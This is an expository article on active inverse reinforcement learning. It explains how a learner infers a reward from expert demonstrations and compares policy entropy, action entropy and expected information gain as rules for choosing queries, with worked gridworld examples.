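# Active inverse reinforcement learning driven by uncertainty about the reward

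## Learning a reward from demonstrations and asking for more

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with an expert's behaviour and searches for the reward function that explains it. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and control theorists had studied a closely related problem since Rudolf Kalman's work in 1964. In active IRL, the learning program can also ask the expert for more information. It keeps a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might have and uses it to decide what to ask next.

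*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, presents two ways to learn from demonstrations. Behaviour cloning copies the expert by learning a policy directly, while IRL learns a reward first. The usual argument for IRL is that a copied policy works only where the expert performed. If a corridor is blocked, the copied policy is useless, but a learner that knows the reward can plan another route. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) made this argument early, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) still build on it in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but caution that a reward learned in one environment does not always carry over to another.

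### A gridworld with terrain of unknown cost

Nearly all of this work describes the expert's task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s. Its dynamics are the starting states and the rules by which actions change the state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

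*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld as its running example, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. The goal cell gives +100 and ends the episode. Ordinary cells give −1. Mud, water and lava each give a reward between −100 and 0 that is unknown to the learner. To simplify the arithmetic, we divide all rewards by ten, so the goal is worth +10, an ordinary cell −0.1, and mud an unknown m between −10 and 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let the agent collect a cell's reward on entering it.

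The return of a walk is its discounted total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The quantity that matters most below is the optimal Q-value, Q*(s,a), the expected discounted return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

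$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here s′ is the next state, and the expectation averages over where the action might lead.

Suppose the agent stands at a fork. The path straight ahead crosses one cell of mud before the goal, and the path around crosses three ordinary cells. Going straight is worth m + 0.9 × 10, which is m + 9. Going around is worth −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.081 + 0.729 × 10, or about 7.02. So going straight is better exactly when m is above −1.98.

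### Why one behaviour fits many rewards

If a faultless expert at the fork walks through the mud, the learner can conclude only that the penalty for mud is less than 1.98. The expert would make the same choice whether the penalty was 0.1 or 1.9, so even a hundred repeats of the demonstration would not help the learner tell these values apart.

This ambiguity arises throughout inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, which is useless because it makes every policy optimal. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone showing a robot how to put a vase in the centre of a table. The goal may be to put the vase in the centre, anywhere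 on the table, or above a cup. The demonstration fits all three goals, and if the robot picks the wrong one, it will make a mistake on the next table.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains why it is hard to recover a reward from behaviour. An observer can see which actions look better than others in the same state, but cannot directly see how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what it leads to.

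Asking the expert more questions resolves only part of the uncertainty about the reward. *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lopes, Melo and Montesano, 2009), which introduced active IRL, distinguishes not knowing what the expert would do in some state, which questions can resolve, from ambiguity that would remain even if the learner knew the expert's policy perfectly. Some of that ambiguity remains after any number of questions in one fixed environment.

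Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007 that the learner should keep a probability distribution over reward functions, which is more sensible than looking for a single answer. All active IRL that relies on uncertainty builds on this idea. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) note in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the IRL systems in real-world use, including one for route-finding in Google Maps, still generally learn one best-guess reward. A learner that holds only a best guess can't tell which question is worth asking, because it has no record of how many other rewards would have fitted as well.

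### Updating on an imperfect expert

Real experts make mistakes, and a learner that assumed otherwise would rule out the true reward the first time the expert slipped. The standard model is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s,a)):

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q^*_r(s,b))}$$

The Q-values have a subscript r because they depend on the reward. The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better action approaches 1. With two actions, the expert picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the difference between their Q-values.

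An expert who errs in this way is in one respect more informative than a perfect one, because the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the expert makes it. A perfect expert's demonstrations could not distinguish a mud penalty of 0.1 from one of 1.9. With β = 2, the expert goes straight about 98% of the time if the penalty is 0.1 and about 54% of the time if it is 1.9, because the two branches are then nearly equal in reward. A hundred repeats are enough to distinguish the two penalties easily.

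Bayes' rule turns such observations into beliefs. Write D for the demonstrations so far and p(r) for the prior, which is what the learner believed about the reward before seeing any. Then

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r) \prod_{(s,a) \in D} P(a \mid s, r)$$

and the left-hand side is the reward posterior. The product treats the expert's choices as independent once the reward is given. Ramachandran and Amir justify this by assuming that the expert follows one fixed policy throughout and is not experimenting or still learning.

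Here is one update in full. Let the learner consider only two rewards, equally likely: mud costs 1, or mud costs 3. Under the first, going straight is better by about 1. Under the second, going round is better by about 1. With β = 2, an expert who holds the first reward goes straight with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), about 0.88, and an expert who holds the second goes straight with probability 0.12. The learner asks, and the expert goes straight. The probability that mud costs 1 becomes

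0.5 × 0.88 / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

One answer moves the learner's belief from 0.50 to about 0.88. A second answer that agrees would raise it to 0.98, and one that disagrees would return it to 0.50. The strength of the evidence depends on β and on the size of the gap at the fork. If β were 0.5, the first answer would raise the belief only to 0.62. With β still at 2 but a gap of 0.1, it would reach 0.55, which is hardly worth an expert's time. Some questions are therefore much more informative than others, and the learner can work out which before it asks.

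The posterior rarely has a usable formula when there are more than a handful of candidate rewards, so programs usually represent it with sampled reward functions, in which likelier ones appear more often. Ramachandran and Amir drew their samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of rewards that needs only the ratio of two posterior probabilities at each step. Faster approximations have followed.

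### The active loop

A query is one request to the expert, such as the right action in a state or a demonstration from a chosen start. An acquisition function is a score that the learner computes for every possible query. With these two pieces the method is short:

1. Compute the reward posterior from the demonstrations so far.
2. Score every possible query with the acquisition function.
3. Put the query with the highest score to the expert.
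4. Add the answer to the demonstrations and recompute the posterior.
5. Stop, or go back to step 2.

Lopes and colleagues described this loop in 2009 without the last step, so their algorithm repeats with no stopping rule. The later papers add one. Brown and colleagues stop when a pessimistic estimate of the learner's remaining loss falls below a chosen threshold in every state. Bajgar and colleagues, in their 2025 experiments, stop when a fixed budget of demonstrations runs out. The methods differ mainly in the score they use in step 2.

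The loop takes computation, so it is worthwhile only if it works better than letting the expert choose what to demonstrate. Demonstrations the expert chooses are repetitive, because an expert who walks to the goal from the usual starting cell passes through the same few cells every time. A good expert also stays well clear of the lava and so never reaches the cells beside it, where a choice between a short cut and a long detour would show how bad lava is. The learner can ask about one of those cells.

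The problem is severe in driving, where the scenarios that matter most for safety are rare. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) cites a finding by the self-driving company Waymo, whose researchers picked out rare scenarios, such as flocks of birds crossing the road and motorcycles out of control, from 6.4 million miles of logs. These made up 0.03% of the data, or about one second per hour of driving. Recording for longer helps little because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) points out, each further hour contains mostly common scenarios, and the rare ones grow steadily more expensive to collect.

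The expert also can't easily fix this by choosing better demonstrations unaided. Brown and colleagues observe that people find it hard to judge what would be informative to a robot, whose body and senses differ from theirs. In a simulated three-lane highway, they gave the learner ordinary demonstrations driven by keyboard. As they added more, its questions shifted toward less frequent states and corner cases that the earlier driving had not covered. This is only an illustration, because the task had no true reward to score the result against.

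A state is worth asking about if it is missing from the demonstrations and also matters to what the learner will do. Rarity alone is not enough because, as Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) point out in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an error in the reward of a hard-to-reach state barely affects how well the resulting policy performs. Somebody also has to put the expert in that state. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) lists the safety, cost and legal reasons why nobody can stage near-collisions on public roads at scale, so for driving the queries belong in a simulator.

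### Learning the reward, or learning to act

Which questions are valuable depends on the learner's purpose. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir distinguished reward learning from apprenticeship learning. In reward learning, the goal is to learn the reward itself, as in the studies Bajgar and colleagues mention of what motivates mice in a maze and what drivers prefer. In apprenticeship learning, the reward is only a means to an apprentice policy, the policy the learner would follow given its current reward posterior. Success is then measured by regret, the return lost by following the apprentice policy instead of the optimal one.

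The apprentice policy that does best on average over the posterior is the optimal policy for the average reward, as Ramachandran and Amir proved in 2007. This holds because a fixed policy's expected return is a sum of the rewards weighted by the discounted number of visits to each state, so averaging the returns gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. At the fork, before any question, the average reward of mud is −2, and going round is slightly better than going straight. After the expert's one answer, the average is about −1.24 and the apprentice goes straight. Its expected regret at the fork drops from about 0.49 to 0.12.

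The two tasks often call for the same questions, but not always. Suppose the learner has already learned the penalty for mud and faces two more junctions, still with β = 2. At the first, the choice is between mud and lava. The learner is sure that mud is better, but the gap is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. At the second, the choice is between mud and water. The gap is 0.25, but the learner has no idea which is better.

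For reward learning, the lava junction is the better place to ask. The expert would choose mud there 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 98% under the other, so an answer gives about 0.19 bits of information on average (a fair coin toss gives one bit). An answer at the water junction gives about 0.04. For apprenticeship learning, the water junction is better because the answer there can change what the apprentice does. The apprentice will choose mud over lava whatever the expert answers, so asking at the lava junction doesn't help unless the apprentice must choose between lava and something else elsewhere on the board. An apprentice that selected its questions for reward learning would keep asking the expert about lava to measure precisely how bad it is, even after it knew enough to avoid it.

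### What most methods take for granted

Papers in this literature often assume that the learner knows the dynamics and β, and that it can ask the expert about any state.

The first assumption is needed because the likelihood depends on Q*, and computing Q* requires knowing where actions lead. Lindner and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2022 with an algorithm that explores an unfamiliar environment while it learns the reward. Bajgar and colleagues returned to it in 2025, assuming full knowledge of everything except the reward.

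The second assumption, that β is known in advance, lets the learner infer the strength of a preference from the rate of mistakes. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policy, but, as Lopes and colleagues noted in 2009, it does change the likelihood. β and the Q-values appear in the Boltzmann formula only as a product, so a careful expert with mild preferences behaves exactly like a careless expert with strong ones. Villin and colleagues still assume a known β in their main analysis in 2026. If the expert's real errors follow some other pattern, the posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward.

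In a simulation, the agent can ask the expert about any state without first travelling to it. In the setting that Lindner and colleagues study, the agent starts in one place and has to travel to a state before it can get the expert's recommendation there.

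## Asking where the expert's action is hardest to predict

In 2009, Lopes and colleagues proposed the first rule for choosing which state to ask about. The learner picks the state where it is least sure how the expert behaves. Their score, policy entropy, measures uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. A later score, action entropy, measures uncertainty about which action the expert will take next. Because of this difference, a learner that uses action entropy can keep asking the same useless question forever.

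### Why uncertainty about the reward cannot rank states

The variance of the reward posterior doesn't rank states, so the learner can't simply ask wherever the reward is most uncertain. As Lopes and colleagues explain, the posterior is a distribution over whole reward functions, so the entire grid has only one.

Scoring each cell by the uncertainty of its own reward doesn't work either. If a corridor cell has an unknown reward but only one exit, the expert takes that exit whatever the reward is, so the learner gains nothing by asking. At the fork in the gridworld above, the agent stands on ordinary ground, whose reward the learner already knows, but asking is still useful because the expert's choice depends on the mud ahead.

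Choosing questions by uncertainty about the Q-values takes future rewards into account, but it had at most an early advantage over random questions when Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) tested it on two kinds of gridworld in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper for a 2024 workshop. On a grid with three unknown terrain types, it beat random questions at first and then did worse, because the learner kept returning to states where no answer could reduce its uncertainty. On grids with a separate random reward in every cell, it had no advantage even at the start. The Boltzmann formula suggests a reason, since adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the expert's probabilities unchanged. For example, the learner can't find out whether two actions are both worth 2 or both worth 8 by watching the expert choose between them.

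### How policy entropy works

A question reveals something about the expert's behaviour, so Lopes and colleagues measured uncertainty there. Each reward function implies a probability for each action in each state, and a distribution over rewards therefore implies a distribution over those probabilities. Their algorithm turns this into a score in five steps:

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
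2. For each one, compute the policy an expert with that reward would follow.
3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins. For each action in each state, find the share of the sampled rewards that put the action's probability in each bin.
4. Compute the entropy of those shares, and average it over the actions available in the state.
5. Query the state with the highest average.

In symbols, if μ(k) is the share of samples that put the probability of action a in state s into bin k, the score is

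$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k} \mu_{s,a}(k)\,\log_2 \mu_{s,a}(k)$$

where |A| is the number of actions. The entropy is zero when all the samples share one bin and largest when they spread evenly over many. The bins are necessary because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the entropy of a continuous quantity is a poor measure of uncertainty (it can even be negative).

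Suppose the learner draws just four rewards for the gridworld, which differ only in the penalty for mud. With β = 2 and ten bins, the fork looks like this:

| Sampled penalty for mud | Probability of going straight | Bin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.9 to 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.8 to 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0 to 0.1 |

The four samples fall in four different bins, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. The probabilities of going round are one minus the sampled values, so they also give 2 bits, and the fork scores 2. In the cell beside the goal, the agent can step into the goal or back onto ordinary ground. Mud doesn't affect that choice, so all four samples give stepping into the goal the same probability, about 0.9. They fall in one bin, and the cell scores 0. The learner is equally uncertain about mud in both places, but that uncertainty affects its prediction of the expert's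 action only at the fork.

The score ignores how far apart the bins are, though this example doesn't show it. Suppose there are two actions, and half the samples put the probability of the first at 0.45 and half at 0.55. The state scores 1 bit, the same as if the two values were 0.05 and 0.95. But one answer from the expert gives about 0.71 bits of information about which half of the samples is right when the values are 0.05 and 0.95, and less than 0.01 bits when they are 0.45 and 0.55. Too few bins make the learner overlook real differences, while too many give nearly every sample its own bin, so that every state where the unknown reward has any effect gets the same top score.

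### The 2009 tests

Lopes and colleagues began with the problem of finding the peak of a curve. The states were the 21 numbers from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the agent could step left or right. The reward was a quadratic function with its maximum at 0.15. The learner was given the quadratic form, but not the location of the turning point or whether it was a peak or a trough. In the opening demonstration, the expert moved inward from the three states at each end, which established that the curve had a peak between −0.8 and 0.8.

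In the run that Lopes and colleagues describe, the learner asked about states 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order. The correct answers are right, left, right and left, which together place the peak between 0.1 and 0.2. They note that this is roughly the bisection method, which finds a point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The learner did this without being programmed to bisect. With β set to 500, the modelled expert almost never erred, so each sampled reward put the probability of going right close to 0 or 1. The entropy is then highest in the state with half the sampled peaks on each side. At first the peak could lie in any of 16 gaps between neighbouring states, and four yes-or-no answers are the fewest that can always separate 16 possibilities.

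A second illustration used a "puddle world", a continuous square in which the agent must reach a goal and avoid a puddle. The learner had to work out where both were and how large the reward and penalty were. It could ask about ten states at a time, and its questions clustered around the goal and the puddle. This is sensible, but Lopes and colleagues did not report a comparison with random questions for this example.

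Lopes and colleagues compared active questions with random ones on two gridworlds, with 50 trials on each. On a 15×15 grid, the only unknown was which cell held the goal. The active learner asked about ten cells at a time and needed about a third as many answers as a learner asking at random to reach the same error in its policy. On a 10×10 grid, each cell had an independent unknown reward between 0 and 1, and the learner asked about two cells at a time. Active questions had no clear advantage there, and Lopes and colleagues concluded that any small gain did not justify the extra computation.

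### Why a shared reward structure matters

When there is a single unknown goal, the expert's action in any cell indicates the goal's direction. If the expert goes north, the learner can rule out the goal positions that would have required another direction, which changes the actions it expects in many other cells. Each answer is one of four directions, so three answers can distinguish at most 64 cases, and the learner needs at least four to identify one goal among 225. If it asks in the right places, it needs far fewer than 225 answers.

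When every cell has an independent reward, the learner can infer much less about the expert's action in one cell from its actions in others. Lopes and colleagues point out that unrestricted reward functions can produce any policy, so knowing the expert's action in 99 cells may not determine its action in the hundredth. The learner then has to ask about almost every cell, and the order hardly matters.

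The structure can be something other than a single goal. In the terrain gridworld, three unknown numbers determine the reward of every patch of mud, water and lava, so a question at one patch of mud is a question about all the mud. Lopes and colleagues also mention a prior that makes neighbouring cells likely to have the same reward. In his 2011 workshop slides, *Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes repeated the conclusion that prior knowledge about the form of the reward affects how useful active questions are. He added that active questions were at least no worse than random ones in the experiments.

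The explanation is convincing, but the two grid experiments are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The grids also differed in size, in how many questions the learner asked at a time, and in how many rewards it sampled (15 for the first grid and 40 for the second). Forty samples are few for estimating a posterior over 100 unknown numbers, and to save computation, Lopes and colleagues drew them only from near one best-guess reward. A learner that estimates its uncertainty poorly will choose poor questions, which could hide a real advantage.

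Later evidence supports this. In their workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues used 7×7 grids with an independent reward in every cell, and found that choosing starting states by expected information gain beat choosing them at random. Even on such a grid, the cells are not really separate problems, because the expert's choice in one depends on rewards several steps away. So shared structure makes active questions far more valuable, but a learner can gain something from them without it.

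In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) drop the assumption that one reward explains everything the expert does. Their model divides the states into regions, each with its own subgoal, and makes states that are close together more likely to share a subgoal. The expert's action in one state therefore helps predict what the expert will do in nearby states.

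They tested active questions on randomly generated decision problems with 100 states and ten actions. The simulated expert took the best action 90% of the time and a random other action otherwise. The learner started from a single observed action, and chose each further question with one of three scores, all computed from its predicted probabilities for the expert's next action:

- Highest entropy: ask where the predicted probabilities are most evenly spread.
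- Least confidence: ask where the likeliest action has the lowest probability.
- Smallest margin: ask where the two likeliest actions are closest together.

The three scores can disagree. Suppose the learner expects two actions with probability 0.5 each in one state, and four actions with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 in another. The margin between the two most likely actions is smaller in the first state, but the other two scores favour the second. In the experiment, the choice of score mattered less than whether the learner used one. Averaged over 200 runs, the learner needed fewer answers to learn a good policy with any of the three scores than with random questions.

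### From action probabilities to actions

The first of those three scores is action entropy. To compute it, the learner averages the expert's policy over the reward posterior, which gives one predicted probability π̂(a|s) for each action, and then takes the entropy of that prediction:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \hat\pi(a \mid s)$$

Action entropy differs from policy entropy in the way that uncertainty about a coin's next toss differs from uncertainty about its bias. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has no uncertainty about its bias but is completely uncertain about the next toss.

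Action entropy therefore adds together two quantities that a learner should keep separate: its ignorance of the reward, which answers can reduce, and the expert's own randomness, which would remain even if the learner knew the reward exactly. In the earlier fork example, when the learner thinks mud is equally likely to carry a penalty of 1 or 3, it predicts each path with probability 0.5, so the action entropy is 1 bit. About 0.53 bits of this come from the expert's tendency to slip, and only the remaining 0.47 bits can be learned. At a second fork whose two paths the learner knows to be equally good, the action entropy is also 1 bit, but there is nothing to learn.

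In the test by Šošić and colleagues, the expert erred at the same rate in every state. A Boltzmann-rational expert instead errs most where actions are close in value, so action entropy can lead the learner to query the wrong states.

Kweon, Hwang and Park extended action entropy to whole demonstrations in 2023. Their learner chooses a starting state and the expert continues from there. As Bajgar and colleagues describe the method, the score of a starting state s₀ is the action entropy summed over the states the expert is expected to pass through:

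$$\alpha(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s_t \in \tau} H(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0\right]$$

Here τ is a demonstration that starts in s₀, and the learner estimates the average by simulating demonstrations from its predicted policy. Lopes had sketched something similar in the 2011 slides, where the learner treats the policy entropy at each state as a reward, plans the path that collects the most of it, and queries the expert along that path.

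### The jail

Summing action entropy along a demonstration makes its weakness worse. Bajgar and colleagues showed this in 2025 with a 6×6 version of the terrain gridworld. The bottom left corner is a "jail", a cell with a negative reward that the agent can never leave. The agent has five actions, one for each direction and one for staying put, and in the jail they all have the same effect.

All five actions in the jail have equal Q-values, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks each with probability 1/5. The action entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions. A demonstration that starts in the jail stays there, so the entropy is at this maximum at every step. In the workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues had to cut demonstrations off after 15 steps because those from the jail would never have ended. Over 15 steps, the entropy in the jail adds up to about 35 bits, and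 no other starting state can have a higher total.

So the learner asks for a demonstration from the jail. The expert's actions there have the same probabilities under every possible reward function, so Bayes' rule leaves the posterior unchanged. The scores don't change either, and the learner asks for another demonstration from the jail.

The experiments matched this prediction. In the workshop paper, the learner using action entropy asked only for demonstrations that started in the jail, across ten random draws of the terrain penalties. Bajgar and colleagues got the same result in the 16 instances they ran for the 2025 paper. Learners using either of two rules based on expected information gain, which discount the expert's own randomness, learned an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 instances.

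The jail was designed as a counterexample, and a programmer who noticed it could forbid questions about it, but the same fault appears in less contrived places. If the learner asks for single actions and may ask about states where the episode has already ended, it will always choose those states, because no action there has any effect. Three equally good actions in an ordinary state can also cause the fault. They give an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the learner will ask there before it asks in a state where one of two actions is best and it doesn't know which, because the entropy of two actions is at most 1 bit.

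Near-ties between actions cause a similar problem, but more slowly. On 8×8 grids with random rewards and no jail, the learner using action entropy made little further progress after about 50 questions. Bajgar and colleagues had seen the same pattern in the workshop paper, where action entropy beat random questions early on and then levelled off. Their explanation is that at first most of the uncertainty about the expert's actions comes from ignorance of the reward, so action entropy is a fair guide. As the learner's knowledge improves, more of the remaining uncertainty comes from the expert's own randomness.

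The workshop paper also wrongly attributed this fault to the 2009 rule. In the jail, every sampled reward gives each action a probability of 1/5, so all the samples fall into one bin and the policy entropy is zero. A learner using policy entropy would therefore ask almost anywhere else first. The 2025 paper objects to the 2009 rule for a different reason.

### When the best action is already known

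That objection concerns learners meant to act well. A learner can be very unsure how often the expert takes each action and still know which action is best.

Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states, each with two actions, and β = 2. In one, called the settled state here, the first action has a reward of 5 or 7 with equal probability and the second has a reward of 1, so the first is always better. In the other, the open state, each action independently has a reward of 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The two actions are equally good with probability 0.82, and each is better than the other with probability 0.09.

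In the settled state, the expert takes the first action with probability 0.9997 if its reward is 5 and 0.999994 if it is 7. These are two equally likely values, so the entropy is 1 bit. In the open state, the probability of the first action is 0.5, 0.88 or 0.12, with chances 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, and the entropy is

−0.82 log₂ 0.82 − 2 × 0.09 log₂ 0.09 = 0.860 bits.

The settled state has the higher score, so the learner asks the expert about it, although no answer could change what the apprentice does. The question is also a poor way to learn the reward, because telling a reward of 5 from one of 7 would require distinguishing an expert who makes a mistake once in 3,000 choices from one who does so once in 160,000.

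These figures treat every distinct probability as a separate outcome, which Lopes and colleagues did not do, so the example shows a failure of a simplified version of the 2009 rule. Bajgar and colleagues used ten bins when they tested policy entropy in their experiments. With ten bins, 0.9997 and 0.999994 both fall in the top bin, so the settled state scores 0, the open state still scores 0.860, and the learner asks the right question.

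The objection still holds when preferences are mild enough for the expert's choice probabilities to fall in different bins. At the earlier junction, the learner already knows that mud is better than lava. If the gap between them is equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 2, and β is still 2, the expert chooses mud with probability 0.60, 0.88 or 0.98. These probabilities fall in three different bins, so the junction scores 1.58 bits. At the junction between mud and water, where the learner doesn't know which is better, the probability of choosing mud is either 0.62 or 0.38, and the score is only 1 bit. The learner therefore asks about mud and lava, even though the answer cannot change the apprentice's choice.

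No number of bins fixes this in general, because the score doesn't depend on whether the expert's answer could change the apprentice's decision. Researchers now use the two entropy rules mainly as baselines. When Bajgar and colleagues tested active questions with their newest method in August 2026, they chose the questions using two other scores, one based on information gain and one based on the risk of high regret.

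## Asking for the most information about the reward

The expected information gain (EIG) is how much the learner expects one answer to reduce its uncertainty about the reward. It equals the action entropy minus the part due to the expert's own randomness. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) choose questions by EIG and call this acquisition function Reward-EIG.

The idea is much older than IRL. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956), using Claude Shannon's entropy to measure how much an experiment reveals about an unknown quantity. David MacKay applied it to programs that choose their own training data in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992). He warned that his criteria all assume a correct set of hypotheses, and that this might be their main weakness. In IRL, that means the true reward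 must be among the candidates and the expert must choose by the Boltzmann formula. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues describe EIG in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) as the most common objective in their field and typically the best-performing one.

### Two ways to compute it

Let A be the action that the expert will take in state s, which the learner doesn't yet know. The EIG is the mutual information between A and the reward r. It has two equal forms:

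$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = H(r \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(r \mid D, A)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{EIG}(s) = H(A \mid s, D) - \mathbb{E}_{r \mid D}\big[H(A \mid s, r)\big]$$

Here H is entropy and D is the demonstrations so far. The top line is the current entropy of the reward posterior, minus its average entropy after the expert answers. The bottom line is the entropy of the expert's action, minus the average entropy it would still have if the learner knew the reward. The two lines are equal because each is the average logarithm of one side of Bayes' rule, P(r|A)/P(r) = P(A|r)/P(A). The bottom line is usually easier to compute, since a state has only a few actions but there may be infinitely many possible rewards.

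At the earlier fork, two equally likely rewards favour opposite paths, each by a Q-value gap of about 1. The action entropy there is 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits come from the expert's own randomness. The expected information gain (EIG) is the remaining 0.47 bits.

By comparison, a state with four actions that are equally good under both rewards has an action entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the reward would leave the entropy at 2 bits, so the EIG is zero. The table also shows how the scores at the fork change if the expert goes straight once and then again.

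| State | Action entropy | Expert's own randomness | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal actions, at any time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Fork, before any answer | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Fork, after one answer | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Fork, after two answers that agree | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.04 |

A learner using action entropy always asks about the state with four equal actions. Even without that state, the fork's action entropy could never fall below 0.53 bits, however well the learner knew the reward. The EIG falls towards zero as answers accumulate, so a learner using it moves on to other states.

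The expected information gain, averaged over the possible answers, can't be negative, but a single answer can leave the learner less certain than before. If the expert goes straight and then goes round, the learner's belief returns to 0.50, and the entropy of the reward posterior rises from 0.53 bits back to 1.

Both forms give an EIG of 0.19 bits at the junction between mud and lava, where the learner knows that mud is better but thinks the gap is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. If the expert chooses mud, which has probability 0.79, the entropy of the posterior drops only from 1 bit to 0.96. If the expert chooses lava, it drops to 0.26, because that mistake would be very unlikely if the gap were 2. The average drop is 0.19 bits. In the form based on the expert's answer, the action entropy is 0.74 bits, of which the expert's own randomness accounts for 0.55, leaving 0.19. Most of the information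 comes from the possibility that the expert will make a mistake. A perfect expert would always choose mud, so the EIG would be zero.

### Estimating the score from samples

With more than a few candidate rewards, the learner has to estimate the EIG from samples of the posterior. This is simple if each question asks for a single action, because a program can go through all the possible answers when there are only a few, as Rainforth and colleagues note. The program averages the action probabilities across the sampled rewards, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average of the entropies computed for each sampled reward.

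For the four sampled mud penalties in the earlier policy-entropy example (0.5, 1, 3 and 5), the probabilities of going straight were 0.95, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. Their average is 0.49, which has an entropy of almost 1 bit, while the entropies of the four individual probabilities average 0.34 bits. The EIG is therefore about 0.66 bits. The policy entropy at this state was 2 bits, but an answer with two options can provide at most 1 bit of information.

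A whole demonstration has far too many possible answers for this. With five actions and 15 steps, there are about 30 billion sequences of actions. Bajgar and colleagues therefore simulate answers, and their workshop paper sets out the procedure for each possible starting state:

1. Draw M reward functions from the posterior, with the optimal Q-values that belong to each.
2. For each one, simulate what a Boltzmann-rational expert with those Q-values would do from that starting state.
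3. Compute the probability of the simulated answer under the Q-values that produced it, and its average probability under all M sets of Q-values.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and average it over all the simulated answers.

With one simulated answer τᵢ for each set of Q-values Qᵢ, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EIG}}(s_0) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tau_i \mid Q_i, s_0)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} p(\tau_i \mid Q_k, s_0)}$$

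The ratio is large when the simulated answer is much more probable under the sampled reward than under the other samples. At the fork, suppose the program draws the penalty of 1 and simulates an expert who goes straight. The ratio is 0.88/0.49, and its logarithm is 0.85 bits. If the program draws the penalty of 3 and the simulated expert goes straight by mistake, the ratio is 0.12/0.49, and its logarithm is about −2.0 bits. These negative terms subtract the effect of the expert's randomness. The environment's transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so only the expert's choices matter.

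The program already has the Q-values, because it needed them to compute the posterior. In the 2025 experiments, drawing the posterior samples took between 5 seconds and about 5 minutes for each question, and computing any of the acquisition functions took negligible time by comparison. In the workshop experiments, where the program simulated two demonstrations for each of 20 sampled rewards, scoring took about 6 seconds and sampling took about 20 seconds.

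Scoring every starting state equally carefully wastes simulations when most states are poor choices. The workshop paper also tests a version that runs a few simulations for each state, then adds more for the state with the highest estimated score plus three standard deviations, because that state might still turn out to be the best. The plain method needed about twice as many simulations to match this version on the randomly generated grids.

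### When there are too few samples

The estimate is too low on average when M is small. In the fork example, two rewards are equally likely. If the program draws only two samples, half the time it draws the same reward twice, so both samples predict the same behaviour and the estimated gain is zero. The other half of the time it draws one of each and gets the correct 0.47 bits. The average estimate is therefore 0.24 bits, half the true value. With 20 samples, the average rises to about 0.45 bits.

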